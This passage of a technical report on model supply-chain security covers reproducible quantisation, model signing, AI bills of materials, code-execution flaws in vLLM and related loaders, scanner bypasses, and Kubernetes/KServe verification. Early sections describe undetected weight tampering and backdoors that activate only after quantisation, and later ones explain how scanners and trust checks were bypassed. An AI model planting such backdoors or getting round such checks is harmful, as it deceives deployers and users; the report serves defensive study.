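Liu and Tsai correctly reproduced one of the eight files using only the information on the model card. Once they supplied the missing details, seven matched bit for bit. The main missing detail was the quantization recipe, because the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the label "4-bit" suggests. The eighth file came from an older llama.cpp release that compiles differently depending on the machine's processor, and none of the six builds they tried reproduced it.

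On arm64, the processor type in recent Apple computers, five of the eight matched, and the 4-bit files also needed a particular compiler setting. A processor can calculate a × b + c and round once at the end, or round after the multiplication and again after the addition. The quantiser searches for the best scale for each small block of weights, and when two scales are nearly tied, the difference in rounding can change which one it picks. A compiler flag makes the two processor types agree on nearly everything Liu and Tsai tested. Its effect on the quality of the one model they measured was too small to distinguish from chance. As of September 2026, the change was still an open proposal in llama.cpp.

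The calibration file is harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai tried to regenerate one from the same sample text, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The differences were tiny, but using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to supply the calibration file itself and include its hash in what they sign.

A verifier that accepts an almost identical copy of a model can miss tampering. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could spread about two million small changes across the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model without exceeding the differences found in honest rebuilds. A more targeted attack made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" and also went undetected, although the same method failed on one of three prompts.

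Checking a random sample of blocks isn't much better. If an attacker alters m of a model's N blocks and the verifier checks k blocks at random, the chance of catching the attack is at most km/N. With 10 altered blocks in a million, a verifier who checks 1% of the model has at best a 10% chance of finding one.

Even an exact match does not prove that a quantised model is safe. Earlier research that Liu and Tsai cite shows that an attacker can prepare a full-precision model that misbehaves only after quantisation. Someone who quantises this model honestly then produces a harmful copy, and everyone who repeats the work gets the same copy.

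Their protocol would have the quantiser sign a list of everything that went into the copy. Independent parties would rebuild the copy and publish whether the result matched, so ordinary users would not have to repeat the work. Until such checks exist, the company in the example would do better to download the signed original, quantise it on its own machines and sign the result. This removes the unknown third party, though the company still has to trust whoever runs the job. It may be the only practical option for a company that uses vLLM, which often runs models quantised with GPU-based methods. Liu and Tsai did not test these methods and think that verifying their output may require hardware evidence instead of rebuilding.

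### Who signs, and who verifies

Some large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA says it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM provides signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity, then verifies the signature and displays the result. Developers don't have to do anything extra, which should help adoption. But the signature shows only which account uploaded the files, and a user who relies on the displayed status is trusting the hub to have checked the signature. Hugging Face matters more for openly published models, and Cesarano and Monperrus cite earlier research that found publishers there rarely sign their provenance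 information.

Much less is known about the people who download models. There seems to be no recent public count of how many verify a signature before loading one. At NVIDIA and IBM, verification is a separate command, so a signature offers no protection unless the user runs it. Arif and colleagues say, without giving figures, that applications running models locally rarely use the available integrity checks. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) go further in *Sentry*, writing that existing machine-learning systems lack any verification of authenticity. That is too sweeping now that some publishers sign their models and the tools exist, but it may describe common practice fairly well.

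Gan and Ghodsi blame slow hashing for part of this. They want users to verify a model every time they load it, because an insider can alter the files after an earlier check. They found that hashing GPT2-XL, an old model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. If GPT2-XL was stored at four bytes per parameter, hashing the company's 140 GB at the same speed would take between nine and ten minutes. Hashing several files at once would reduce that, and their own system, which computes the hashes on the GPU, ran up to 269 times as fast as the version they compared it with. Forgetting to run the check is easier to fix than slow hashing, since the company can have its cluster run the check automatically. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes an add-on that does this.

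### AI bills of materials

A signature can identify who signed a model, but a company may also want to know which model it derives from, which data was used to train it and which licence applies. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable file that lists such facts. It enforces nothing by itself. A model listed as "non-commercial" will still start in a commercial product unless a program reads that entry and blocks it.

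Most records would give a program that checks them little useful information. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an open-source tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The tool scores each record out of 100 by how many fields are filled in, and the average was 54.31. Basic identification was always present, but the section on the model's data, limitations and intended use was on average only 19.51% complete, and just 211 records had a meaningful description. The tool may account for part of the shortfall. Almost every model got the same score for general metadata, which suggests that the tool can't find some of those facts no matter where publishers put them.

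Provenance records are less complete across Hugging Face as a whole. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that, of 1.9 million models, 29.6% named the model they were based on and 7.1% named a training dataset. Erfan and colleagues found datasets in a higher share of their records, 39%, probably because they left out the many models that hardly anyone downloads.

Gaps in provenance records matter when a dataset turns out to be flawed. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train many image generators. They recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus say that nobody could automate the withdrawal, because no software linked the dataset to the models that came from it. They add that bills of materials describe each model separately and do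 not record which models derive from others.

The company could make its internal registry refuse any model whose record leaves important fields empty. Based on figures from Erfan and colleagues, requiring a stated licence would reject about 27% of the models they examined, and requiring a named dataset would reject about 61%. The dataset rule would probably lead to a long list of exceptions within weeks. Both rules check only whether an entry exists, and the publisher, who wants the model accepted, usually writes that entry.

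## Checks inside model loaders and serving engines

Once the weights reach the node, vLLM loads the files into memory as a working model. For some models, this step runs code that the publisher supplied, before the service answers any requests. At the hypothetical company, such code could read the support team's conversations as they arrive.

### Why loading a model can run code

One way a model file can run malicious code is through pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a short program that the loader runs to rebuild the saved object, and its instructions can import and call almost any Python function on the machine. A normal model file calls functions that rebuild arrays of weights, but a malicious one can run operating-system commands. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites public warnings about this risk going back to 2011. Pickle spread anyway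 because it is easy to use, and PyTorch, the main library for building models, still relies on it.

The other route is custom Python code. A settings file is enough to describe a model built from standard parts, but researchers who invent a new part also have to publish the code that defines how the weights are used, or every user would have to write it. The publisher puts Python files in the model's repository and names them in its settings, and the loader imports and runs them. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Nearly two-thirds of these models generate text, and the paper gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example.

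A common defence against malicious pickle files is a scanner that reads them without running them and looks for calls to dangerous functions. For custom code, the common defence is a setting called `trust_remote_code`, which Hugging Face's Transformers library and vLLM both offer. If it is False, the loader is supposed to refuse to run Python from the model's repository.

These defences hardly overlap. Siddiq and colleagues ran four common scanners, including PickleScan, on the repositories they had collected. The scanners mostly look at saved model files, and none reported anything in the Python code that runs during loading. None of the five model hubs in the study isolates custom code while it runs, so the setting matters a lot. Siddiq and colleagues also found forum posts by developers who mistakenly thought that switching the setting on only let the loader read a model's metadata.

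### How code ran in vLLM despite `trust_remote_code=False`

Between December 2025 and March 2026, vLLM's developers disclosed three flaws that let a model's code run even when the user had forbidden it. Each has at least one CVE number, an identifier from a public catalogue of security flaws.

| Flaw | Disclosed | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | December 2025 | One settings class ran custom code without checking the setting | Before the March 2026 disclosure |
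| CVE-2026-22807 | January 2026 | The step that selects a model's code did not check the setting | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-27893, also listed as CVE-2026-4944 | March 2026 | Two model files always set it to True | 0.18.0 |

The first flaw was in the code that reads the settings of one Nemotron vision model. According to Corgea's *vLLM vulnerable to remote code execution via transformers_utils/get_config*, a copy of the project's advisory, this code ran whatever Python module the settings named, even one in a different repository. A harmless-looking model could therefore load malicious code. The company's registry could have inspected every file it downloaded and found nothing wrong, because the malicious code was not among them.

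The second flaw affected more models. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, explains that vLLM loaded all the custom modules in a model's settings while working out which code to use for that model. It did not check whether the user allowed this. The code ran as the server started, so an attacker who could influence the model's files did not need access to the running service.

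In the third case, two files that add support for the NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5 models passed the value True instead of the user's choice when loading a component of the model. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) notes that vLLM already included both earlier fixes, but these two files were on different code paths. A company that ran one of these models and had updated to 0.14.0 in January was still exposed until it installed 0.18.0. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* lists the company's AI Inference Server and OpenShift AI as affected when they load these models.

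The two CVE numbers almost certainly refer to the same flaw. GitHub assigned the first. Lutra Security's *Hardcoded trust_remote_code=True in vllm-project/vllm Bypasses User Security Control* (2026) shows that huntr assigned the second, which was published two months later and describes the same hard-coded value in the same two files. OSV's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) does not list the second number as an alias, so software that matches flaws by number could count this one twice.

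All three flaws arose because vLLM can import custom code in several places, and the developers had to remember to apply the user's setting in each one. If there were 20 such places and developers got each one right 99% of the time, the chance that all 20 were right would be only about 82%, and support for new models keeps adding more places. The advisory for the third flaw recommends passing the user's setting through in the two files. This repairs those files, but the next person who adds a model can make the same mistake.

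A more reliable fix is to put the check inside the function that imports the code, so that every path goes through it. This meets Anderson's condition that a reference monitor run on every access. Hugging Face did this in Diffusers, its library for image and video models, with version 0.38.0 in May 2026, after the security firm Zafran found similar flaws there. Earlier versions downloaded a model in two requests and checked only what arrived in the first, as The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) reports, citing Zafran. Someone who changed the repository between the two requests could get unchecked code onto the user's machine. Zafran put that gap at about 0.3 seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. Other variants did not depend on timing, because the check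 and the loader classified different files as custom code.

vLLM also depends on the libraries beneath it. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* describes a flaw in Transformers itself, CVE-2026-4372, that let a model's settings file run code with `trust_remote_code=False`. It affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that also had an optional package called "kernels", and version 5.3.0 fixed it. Users downloaded the affected versions an estimated 232 million times in six months. Far fewer machines were presumably at risk, since automated systems download the same library again and again and not every machine had the extra package.

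### Why scanners miss malicious files

PickleScan, an open-source tool that Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, checks the functions a pickle file imports against a blocklist of dangerous ones. *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), published by JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, describes three ways to bypass PickleScan.

The first, CVE-2025-10155, arose because PickleScan identified a file's type by its extension, while PyTorch used its contents. PickleScan could therefore read a file with the wrong method, get an error and miss the malicious instructions, while PyTorch loaded the file normally. CVE-2025-10156 concerned archives with wrong checksums, the values used to detect accidental damage. PickleScan stopped with an error, whereas PyTorch ignored the checksums and loaded the model.

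Both flaws are dangerous if the software around the scanner treats a failed scan as a clean one, which is another case of failing open. JFrog advises companies to remove any model whose scan fails, whatever the reason.

The third flaw, CVE-2025-10157, was in the blocklist. PickleScan looked for exact module names, so it labeled a file "suspicious" instead of "dangerous" if the file reached a dangerous function through a related class. JFrog reported all three flaws in June 2025, and PickleScan's maintainer fixed them in version 0.0.31 that September.

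Sources disagree about how serious they were. JFrog scores each 9.3 out of 10 (critical), but OSV's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025) scores the first 7.8 (high). OSV classes that attack as local, presumably because the victim has to load the file on their own machine. Yet OSV scores the second and third vLLM flaws 8.8 as network attacks, although they also require someone to load a malicious model. A company that sets update deadlines by these scores could treat similar flaws quite differently.

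A patch can make the scanner read files as PyTorch does, but its blocklist would still be incomplete, because Python has too many functions that someone could misuse. An allowlist instead permits only functions known to be needed. JFrog argues that strict allowlists slow developers down and tempt them to switch the check off, and that a well-maintained blocklist is a better compromise. Kellas and colleagues tested both approaches on 84 malicious pickle models, some synthetic, and 252 harmless ones.

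| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models rejected, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist, applied without loading the file | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Blocklist, applied while the file loads | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | Fixed allowlist | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Allowlist worked out for each library | 0 | 51 |

PickleBall is the researchers' own system, so its score needs independent confirmation. The allowlists stopped every attack in the test but also blocked many legitimate models. All 95 harmless models that PyTorch's loader rejected came from four of the 16 libraries in the sample. The number of legitimate models an allowlist blocks therefore depends mostly on which libraries a company uses.

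Blocklists also raise false alarms. If one model in 1,000 were malicious, ModelScan at these rates would raise about 70 false alarms for every malicious model it caught.

A model-sharing site can label a file safe even when none of its scanners support the file's format. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, uploaded working attacks to Hugging Face with its permission. Two of them used Skops, a format for models from scikit-learn, a popular library of simpler models. No scanner on the site supported Skops, so "Not scanned" would have been accurate, but Hugging Face labelled both files "Safe".

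### Formats and loaders without the dangerous option

Files in the safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, contain the weights and a description of how to lay them out in memory, but no instructions to call functions. Kellas and colleagues report that the format has passed independent security audits and that they know of no dangerous operations in it.

Researchers agree less about ONNX, a format that represents a model as a graph of predefined operations. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists it among the formats that let an attacker inject code. Digregorio and colleagues think this is unlikely because the set of operations is so limited. Kellas and colleagues say that attackers could abuse some of the operations in specific settings, but that nobody has seen a real attack.

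Storing weights in safetensors prevents only attacks that run code through a pickled weights file. It would not have prevented the three vLLM flaws, which all worked through a model's settings and Python modules. Custom code that a user has chosen to trust can also load its own pickle file. Siddiq and colleagues found that this kind of unsafe loading was the most common weakness that one of their code-analysis tools reported in Hugging Face repositories, although the tool flagged fewer than 5% of the repositories with custom code.

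Adoption is also incomplete. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Users downloaded the repositories that offered only pickle more than 400 million times a month. The share may have fallen in the year and a half since, as Llama 4 and Qwen3, two large language models released in April 2025, came out in safetensors. But publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, and people who adapt a model sometimes add a pickle file containing their training settings.

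For models still stored in pickle format, PyTorch has a restricted loader that permits only a short list of functions and has been the default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models and found that 15.4% contained at least one the loader would reject. Flair, a text-analysis library, deliberately switches the restricted loader off whenever it loads one of its own models, so that those models keep working. A user who relies on PyTorch's safe default therefore gets unrestricted loading without asking for it. The third vLLM flaw had a similar result, but it was unintentional.

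Allowlists can also have bugs. Keras, a library that Google develops, stores a model's structure as JSON, a plain-text data format, and has a setting called `safe_mode` that should block dangerous content. Digregorio and colleagues got past it three times:

- Keras turned names in the JSON into Python functions with very little checking, so a model could name a function that had nothing to do with Keras. Version 3.9 limited the names to an allowlist, mainly of Keras's own modules.
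- They then attacked it using functions from those permitted modules, including one that turns `safe_mode` off. Keras's developers responded with further restrictions.
- With an older file format, Keras accepted `safe_mode=True` and ignored it without a warning. Version 3.11.3 fixed this.

Google's security team responded to the report of the third flaw by saying that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the flaw. Google's team had a point, though, because a format that can describe arbitrary Python objects is nearly as powerful as code, even if it is written as plain text, so its safety depends on every check in the loader being right. Skops had the same weakness. In two of its flaws, the loader checked one part of the file and then acted on another.

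A reassuring name can give users false confidence in a check. Digregorio and colleagues showed short loading scripts to 53 people who had shared or loaded models before. When `safe_mode` was off, 44 worried that the model might run arbitrary code, compared with only eight when it was on. Their average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10. The sample is small and came partly from social media, but the change is large.

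### What a patch cannot fix

The vLLM flaws were bugs that let a model's code run even with `trust_remote_code=False`, contrary to the documentation, and updates fixed them. In a version without such bugs, the setting is mandatory for an outsider who uploads a malicious model, because the outsider can't change how the company starts vLLM.

The company's own engineer can bypass the check on custom model code, most simply by starting vLLM with `trust_remote_code` set to True. If the company locks the start-up command, an engineer with write access to the installed software can edit the library instead, since much of vLLM and Transformers consists of ordinary Python files. Siddiq and colleagues found developers on public forums who had changed a library's internals to get round its trust requirements. These developers seem to have wanted only to get a model working, but someone with harmful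 intent could make the same edit.

Updating vLLM cannot stop whoever controls the process from removing its checks, because they can also remove any check the update adds. Likewise, if even one attempt to keep an outsider's malicious code out of vLLM fails, that code shares vLLM's memory and can alter the checks that should run later, such as the layer that Zhang and colleagues built to hold back a model's answers.

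The company can still depend much less on the loader. Its registry could accept only safetensors weights and refuse repositories that contain Python files. That would exclude some new models, but only a small share of the total, going by the figures from Siddiq and colleagues. These rules would not have stopped the first vLLM flaw, which allowed code to be fetched from a second repository. Red Hat's advice on the third flaw, to restrict network access to untrusted repositories, would help here too. If the serving machines can't reach the public hub, they can't download code from it through a flaw of that kind, including one that nobody has discovered yet.

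Neither measure restricts an administrator with root access, who can change both the library and the network rules. The operating system's kernel, or another layer outside the vLLM process, has to enforce limits on what that process may read or run.

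## Checks at cluster admission and during model download

The employee in the example starts vLLM by submitting a description of the service to the Kubernetes cluster, which accepts or refuses it. The company could enforce its signature rule at that point, outside the vLLM process and the employee's control. But in many deployments the cluster decides before any of the weights arrive.

### What the cluster can verify when it accepts a service

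A request to run a model goes through these steps:

1. The cluster's control server identifies the sender and checks that they may create services.
2. Programs called mutating webhooks may alter the description of the pod. KServe has one that adds the helper program that downloads the model.
3. Admission policies accept or reject the altered description.
4. The control software assigns the pod to a node, where an agent called the kubelet arranges the download of the container images.
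5. Any init containers, which are set-up programs, run and exit. KServe's download helper is one of these. The model server then starts.

A check at step 3 works well for container images. An image's address can end in a tag or a digest. A tag is a label, such as "latest", that the publisher can move to a different image, while a digest is a hash that identifies one exact image. When somebody creates a pod, the sample rule in Kyverno's *image validating policy* checks the signatures on the pod's images against trusted keys or certificates. If an image's address ends in a digest, nobody can swap the image during the download, because the node's software hashes what it receives and rejects anything that doesn't match.

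A model in ordinary storage has no such protection. KServe passes the model's address, such as an Amazon S3 folder, to the download helper as text. Kliukovkin points out that image verifiers do not extract this address, and that the contents at that address can change. A cluster can therefore confirm that it is running the genuine vLLM and then load altered weights into it.

An admission policy could look up the files itself and check their signature before accepting the pod. Kliukovkin objects that the files can change between the lookup and the download. This gap can be long, since downloading 140 GB took about 39 minutes in his tests. KServe also downloads the model again for every replica (extra copy of the service) it starts. If someone alters the stored files at noon, replicas started that morning and replicas started that afternoon run different weights under the same approved description.

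### Four delivery paths in KServe

Kliukovkin's July 2026 study compares four ways of getting a model to the server. The main difference for security is which component fetches the weights. KServe's download helper is called the storage initializer.

| Path | Who fetches the weights | Does the node keep a copy? | Can an admission rule bind the approved reference to the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
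| Sidecar image | The node's container software | Yes | Yes, if the reference is a digest |
| Image volume | The kubelet, through the container software | Yes | Yes, if the reference is a digest and the policy tool reads it |
| Image pulled by the initializer | KServe's download helper | No | No |
| Object storage or model hub | KServe's download helper | No | No |

In the sidecar path, the weights come in a container image, which KServe runs in a second container beside the model server. The image's address appears in the pod description, so an admission rule can check it. The server reaches the weights through a link in /proc, the directory where Linux lists running processes. According to older KServe documentation, this requires all the containers in the pod to see each other's processes, which weakens the isolation between them.

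An image volume does the same job without the second container, because the pod mounts the image as a read-only folder. Kubernetes (2024) introduced this as an experimental feature in version 1.31 and cited demand from AI users. The design proposal, Kubernetes' *KEP-4639*, gives the further reason that keeping such files out of the main image reduces vulnerabilities. The feature became stable in version 1.36, and KServe has merged Kliukovkin's code for using it. But today's policy tools need custom configuration to find image references in volumes. Without it, a company that believes it verifies every image may be missing the one that holds its model.

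Packaging a model as an image does not by itself make it verifiable at admission. On the third path in the table, KServe's helper pulls the image from the registry and unpacks it, which suits older clusters that lack image volumes. The image can be the same one the other two paths use, with the same digest and signature, but the helper fetches it after admission, and the policy tools again receive only a piece of text. Kliukovkin wrote this path too, and KServe was still reviewing it in July.

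He calls object storage the prevailing pattern, based on KServe's documentation and defaults, but gives no count. Harbor's *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* also says that companies manage models less carefully than containers. Harbor develops a registry for container images, so it has an interest in companies moving their models into one.

Models can also be loaded from the cluster's own storage. Red Hat's *Storing models* describes dragging model files into a folder there and then choosing that storage when deploying. Anyone who can write to that folder can presumably change the model between deployments. KServe can also cache models on the nodes, and *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) reports that teams can now have such caches for their own namespaces. Kliukovkin left these caches out of his comparison.

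The paths that an admission rule can verify are slower on the first start but much faster on later ones. With 140 GB of data, the first start took 76 minutes with an image volume and 39 minutes from object storage. The image volume took longer because the container software writes the image to disk and then unpacks it on the same disk. Later starts on the same node took 12 seconds with the image volume but 41 minutes from object storage, because the helper had to download everything again. Over two starts, the image volume took less time in total.

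If the company in the example switches to image volumes, it will probably have to build the image itself, since the publisher released loose files. The image then carries the company's signature, and the cluster can confirm only that the company packaged it. Someone still has to verify the publisher's signature during packaging.

### Checking the model in the download helper

Kliukovkin wants KServe's helper to check models that stay in object storage. The helper is the only part of KServe that handles every downloaded byte, and the project already uses it to decrypt models. The service description would state an expected digest, a required signer or both, and the model server would start only after the files had passed the check.

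A pinned digest has to cover a whole folder, so Kliukovkin defines it over a list of the files' hashes. A required signature uses the OMS format and an approved identity or key. The two checks stop different substitutions by someone who has taken over the storage:

| What the attacker puts in storage | Pinned digest | Approved signer | Approved signer, model name and version |
|---|---|---|---|
| An altered copy | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
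| A different model from the same publisher | Blocked | Accepted | Blocked |
| An older version of the right model | Blocked | Accepted | Blocked |

Old releases keep their valid signatures, so an attacker who can write to the company's storage could restore a version with a known fault (a rollback attack). The attacker could also substitute another of the publisher's models, perhaps one with weaker safety training. Kliukovkin's policy therefore specifies the signer, the model and, if the signature records it, the version. If the signature doesn't record the version, an older release of the right model still passes. He lists how to require a recent version as an open question.

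The pinned digest blocks everything in the table, but this protection depends on where the engineer got the digest. An employee who downloads the outsider's similarly named model and computes its digest will pin the wrong model. It would be safer to check the publisher's signature once, when the company approves the model, and then pin the digest of the approved files. Someone has to change the pin at every update, which is a nuisance but leaves a record of each change. Kliukovkin says pinning does not yet work well with Hugging Face addresses whose contents can change.

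In enforce mode, the helper would refuse to start the service after any error, including a missing signature file, an unreachable verification service or a crash in the verifier. This is necessary because an attacker who controls the storage could otherwise bypass the check by deleting the signature. It also lets that attacker prevent new replicas from starting, a drawback Kliukovkin explicitly accepts.

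Since warn mode is not a security control, he would let a team choose it for its own namespace only if the team has cluster-wide rights. Otherwise a careless team could downgrade its own checks to warnings without anyone noticing.

The proposal, RFC #5789, was still under review when the study came out in July 2026. It is unconfirmed whether KServe has merged it since. An earlier KServe guide, from March, lists the download helper's features and includes no digest or signature check. The description of KServe's Python package, now at version 0.21.0, doesn't mention one either. (Neither of the two files in that release has its own provenance metadata.) A company should assume that its installation lacks the check until a test with a deliberately altered model shows otherwise.

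### What it costs to hash 140 GB

Reading every byte of a large model sounds expensive, so Kliukovkin measured three variants of the download:

| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without a check | 190 s | 2,220 s |
| Hash during the download | 190 s | 2,220 s |
| Hash after the download | 204 s (+7%) | 3,407 s (+53%) |

Hashing the data during a 140 GB download added less than 0.1% to the download time, because the processor could hash the data faster than it arrived. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added almost 20 minutes.

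These are medians of ten runs, or five at 140 GB, on one rented machine with 8 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. The machine ran a one-node cluster and also hosted the object storage. The files were mostly random data in the sizes of real models.

The 53% penalty is mostly due to a slow disk. The disk could read 125 MiB per second, so reading 140 GB once would take about 1,070 seconds, and the separate pass added 1,186. At 14 GB, much of the data was still in memory, and the pass took only 13 seconds, or about 1 GB per second. At that speed, 140 GB would take a little over two minutes, so a company with fast disks should see a much smaller penalty for checking afterwards.

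Hashing added almost no time to the download, but this result also depends on the set-up. The data arrived at about 63 MB per second, and even the slower hashing that Gan and Ghodsi measured, roughly 250 MB per second, would have kept up. Over a data-centre network that delivers several gigabytes per second, one processor core could not hash fast enough, and the helper would have to hash several files at once. Kliukovkin did not measure the signature check, which may need to contact outside services, though the time this takes does not grow with the size of the model.

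Kliukovkin is not a neutral judge, because he wrote the code for two of the four delivery paths and the proposal for the integrity check. But he published his test software and raw data so that others can repeat the work, and he reports that the first start with his own image volumes takes twice as long as a plain download. The hashing result is unsurprising, given how slowly the data arrived. I expect it to hold on similar hardware, but it is little evidence of what would happen in a cluster with many nodes downloading at once.

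### Changes after the check

The helper checks the files once and leaves them in a folder that the pod's containers can share. The model server has read-only access, but another container in the pod, or a person with permission to run commands inside it, may be able to write there. If the files are changed after the check but before vLLM reads them, vLLM will serve unverified weights. Kliukovkin's design narrows this time-of-check to time-of-use gap but does not close it.

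If vLLM crashes, Kubernetes can restart that one container without running the init containers again. The server then loads whatever is in the same folder without a new check, perhaps weeks after the last one. OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature each time somebody uses the model, and this kind of restart skips that check. The company could replace the whole pod after every crash to force a new download and check, but for a 140 GB model on Kliukovkin's test machine, that would take about 40 minutes.

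Image volumes do better here, because the folder is read-only in every container. But the node evidently doesn't hash the stored image again at each start, because a start with 140 GB of data took 12 seconds, and the disk would have needed almost 18 minutes just to read it all. Someone with root access to the node could therefore alter the unpacked files after the download, and later starts would probably use them.

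### Sigstore's model validation operator

Companies that want a signature check now can try Sigstore's model validation operator, a program that automates the check in Kubernetes. When somebody creates a pod with a particular label, the operator adds an init container that verifies the model's signature. If verification fails, the init container exits with an error and the model server never starts.

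A pod without the label starts unchecked, so whoever writes the pod description can skip the check. Adding the label later has no effect until someone recreates the pod. The company can fix this with an admission policy that rejects any model-serving pod without the label. The company also has to restrict who can edit the settings object that names the approved signer. According to Sigstore's introduction of the program, each namespace could have only one such object, so a team with models from two publishers would presumably need two namespaces.

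The program verifies files on an already mounted volume, such as the cluster storage in Red Hat's instructions. It does not support KServe's addresses or download helper, and it has no option to pin a digest. Kliukovkin's proposal covers the downloads, so the two are more complementary than his criticism of the program suggests. Sigstore called its version alpha software. Kliukovkin mentions that it also has a prototype mode, which keeps checking the files while the service runs.

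As Sigstore describes it, the cluster admits a pod before the program checks the model on the node, and pods without the label skip the check. Red Hat, which ships its own version, therefore overstates what the program does when it says in its product catalogue that the program ensures that only models of proven authenticity enter the cluster. Sigstore planned to add a check at admission for models packaged as images, which would verify a signed list of their contents without downloading the weights.

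### Who can still avoid the check

An engineer with permission to edit the service description could delete the instructions for Kliukovkin's check, but an admission policy can prevent this by rejecting any service whose description doesn't require a signature from an approved publisher. The policy makes the check compulsory, but it can't inspect the weights, so the download helper carries out the check.

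The policy also has to cover the other delivery paths. An image volume bypasses the helper, so an employee could avoid the signature check by changing the type of address. The company would have to verify those images at admission or forbid that type of address. An employee could also skip KServe and submit an ordinary pod that runs vLLM, which can download a model directly from Hugging Face. The pod would pass an image check because the vLLM image is genuine. Blocking the serving machines' access to Hugging Face would stop this download.

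Cluster administrators have more ways to bypass the checks. KServe lets them replace the helper that downloads models from a given type of address with their own container, for instance to look up models in an internal registry. If that container didn't verify signatures, every service using that type of address would lose the check, even though its description would still require it. An administrator can also delete the admission policy. Someone with root access to the node can change the downloaded weights without either permission, because they are ordinary files on its disk.

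## Enforcing licence terms and access rules

A model with a genuine signature from an approved publisher can still break the hypothetical company's other two rules. Its licence may forbid commercial use, or someone outside the customer-support team may send it requests. Checking the model's files alone cannot establish whether either rule has been broken.

### Which licence terms software can decide

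| Licence term | What a program would have to know | Can it decide? |
|---|---|---|
| The licence must be on the company's approved list | The licence label | Yes, if the label is right |
| Copies must include the licence text and copyright notice | The files in the copy | Yes |
| Companies above a certain size need a separate licence | User numbers or revenue | Only with outside data |
| No commercial use | The purpose of the service | Only if someone declares it |
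| No use outside a named region | The place each request concerns | Sometimes |
| No military or harmful use | Who is asking, and what they do with the answer | Rarely |

Suppose a licence is free for companies with fewer than a million monthly users. The deployment pipeline doesn't record how many users the company has, so the check needs a figure from the sales or analytics department, and someone has to decide whether to include a subsidiary's users. The check also has to run on a schedule, because a service that passes in March may exceed the limit in September without anyone deploying anything.

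Bans on particular uses vary more than the table suggests in how easily software can enforce them. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) gives sample clauses for five real models. One clause forbids using a weather model to make forecasts outside the north-eastern United States, the region its training data covers. A program could enforce that by comparing the coordinates in each request with the region's boundary. Another clause forbids using an image-captioning model to identify things for visually impaired people, because a wrong caption could endanger them. The software receives a picture and returns a caption, with no information about who will hear it read aloud.

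Bans on military use are even harder to enforce, because a tourist and an army planner could both ask a model to translate the same paragraph about a bridge. Some clauses are too vague for even a human reviewer to apply. Contractor and colleagues cite the licence for the data format JSON, which says that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil", and point out that most users can convince themselves that they comply.

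Many popular models have no acceptable-use policy (a list of forbidden uses), or have one where an automated check won't find it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found that 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable-use policy. The second figure leaves out Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for Qwen on its website, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it.

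### What a licence gate reads

A licence gate checks a model's licence against a list of licences the company accepts. On Hugging Face, the publisher states the licence in a header at the top of the model card, the page that describes the model. The gate reads the licence from this header when someone copies the model into the company's registry. It lets the model in if the licence is accepted, blocks it if the licence is forbidden, and should send any other case to a person.

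The gate works well against the careless employee, as long as they can't edit the list. If the variant they found is labelled "cc-by-nc-4.0", a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, the gate stops it before it reaches the cluster. But an outsider who uploads a model also writes its label, and can get past the gate by entering "mit", a very permissive licence.

Licence labels are often wrong without any bad intent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced family trees linking adapted models to the models they came from. They found that as models are adapted, licences drift from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive and copyleft ones. (A copyleft licence requires anyone who passes on a modified version to keep it under the same terms.) For example, models under the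 Llama 3 licence tend to come earlier in the family trees than models labelled Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. A developer who adapts a model usually can't remove the original owner's restrictions by choosing a new label, and Laufer and colleagues note that some of these changes depart from the original terms.

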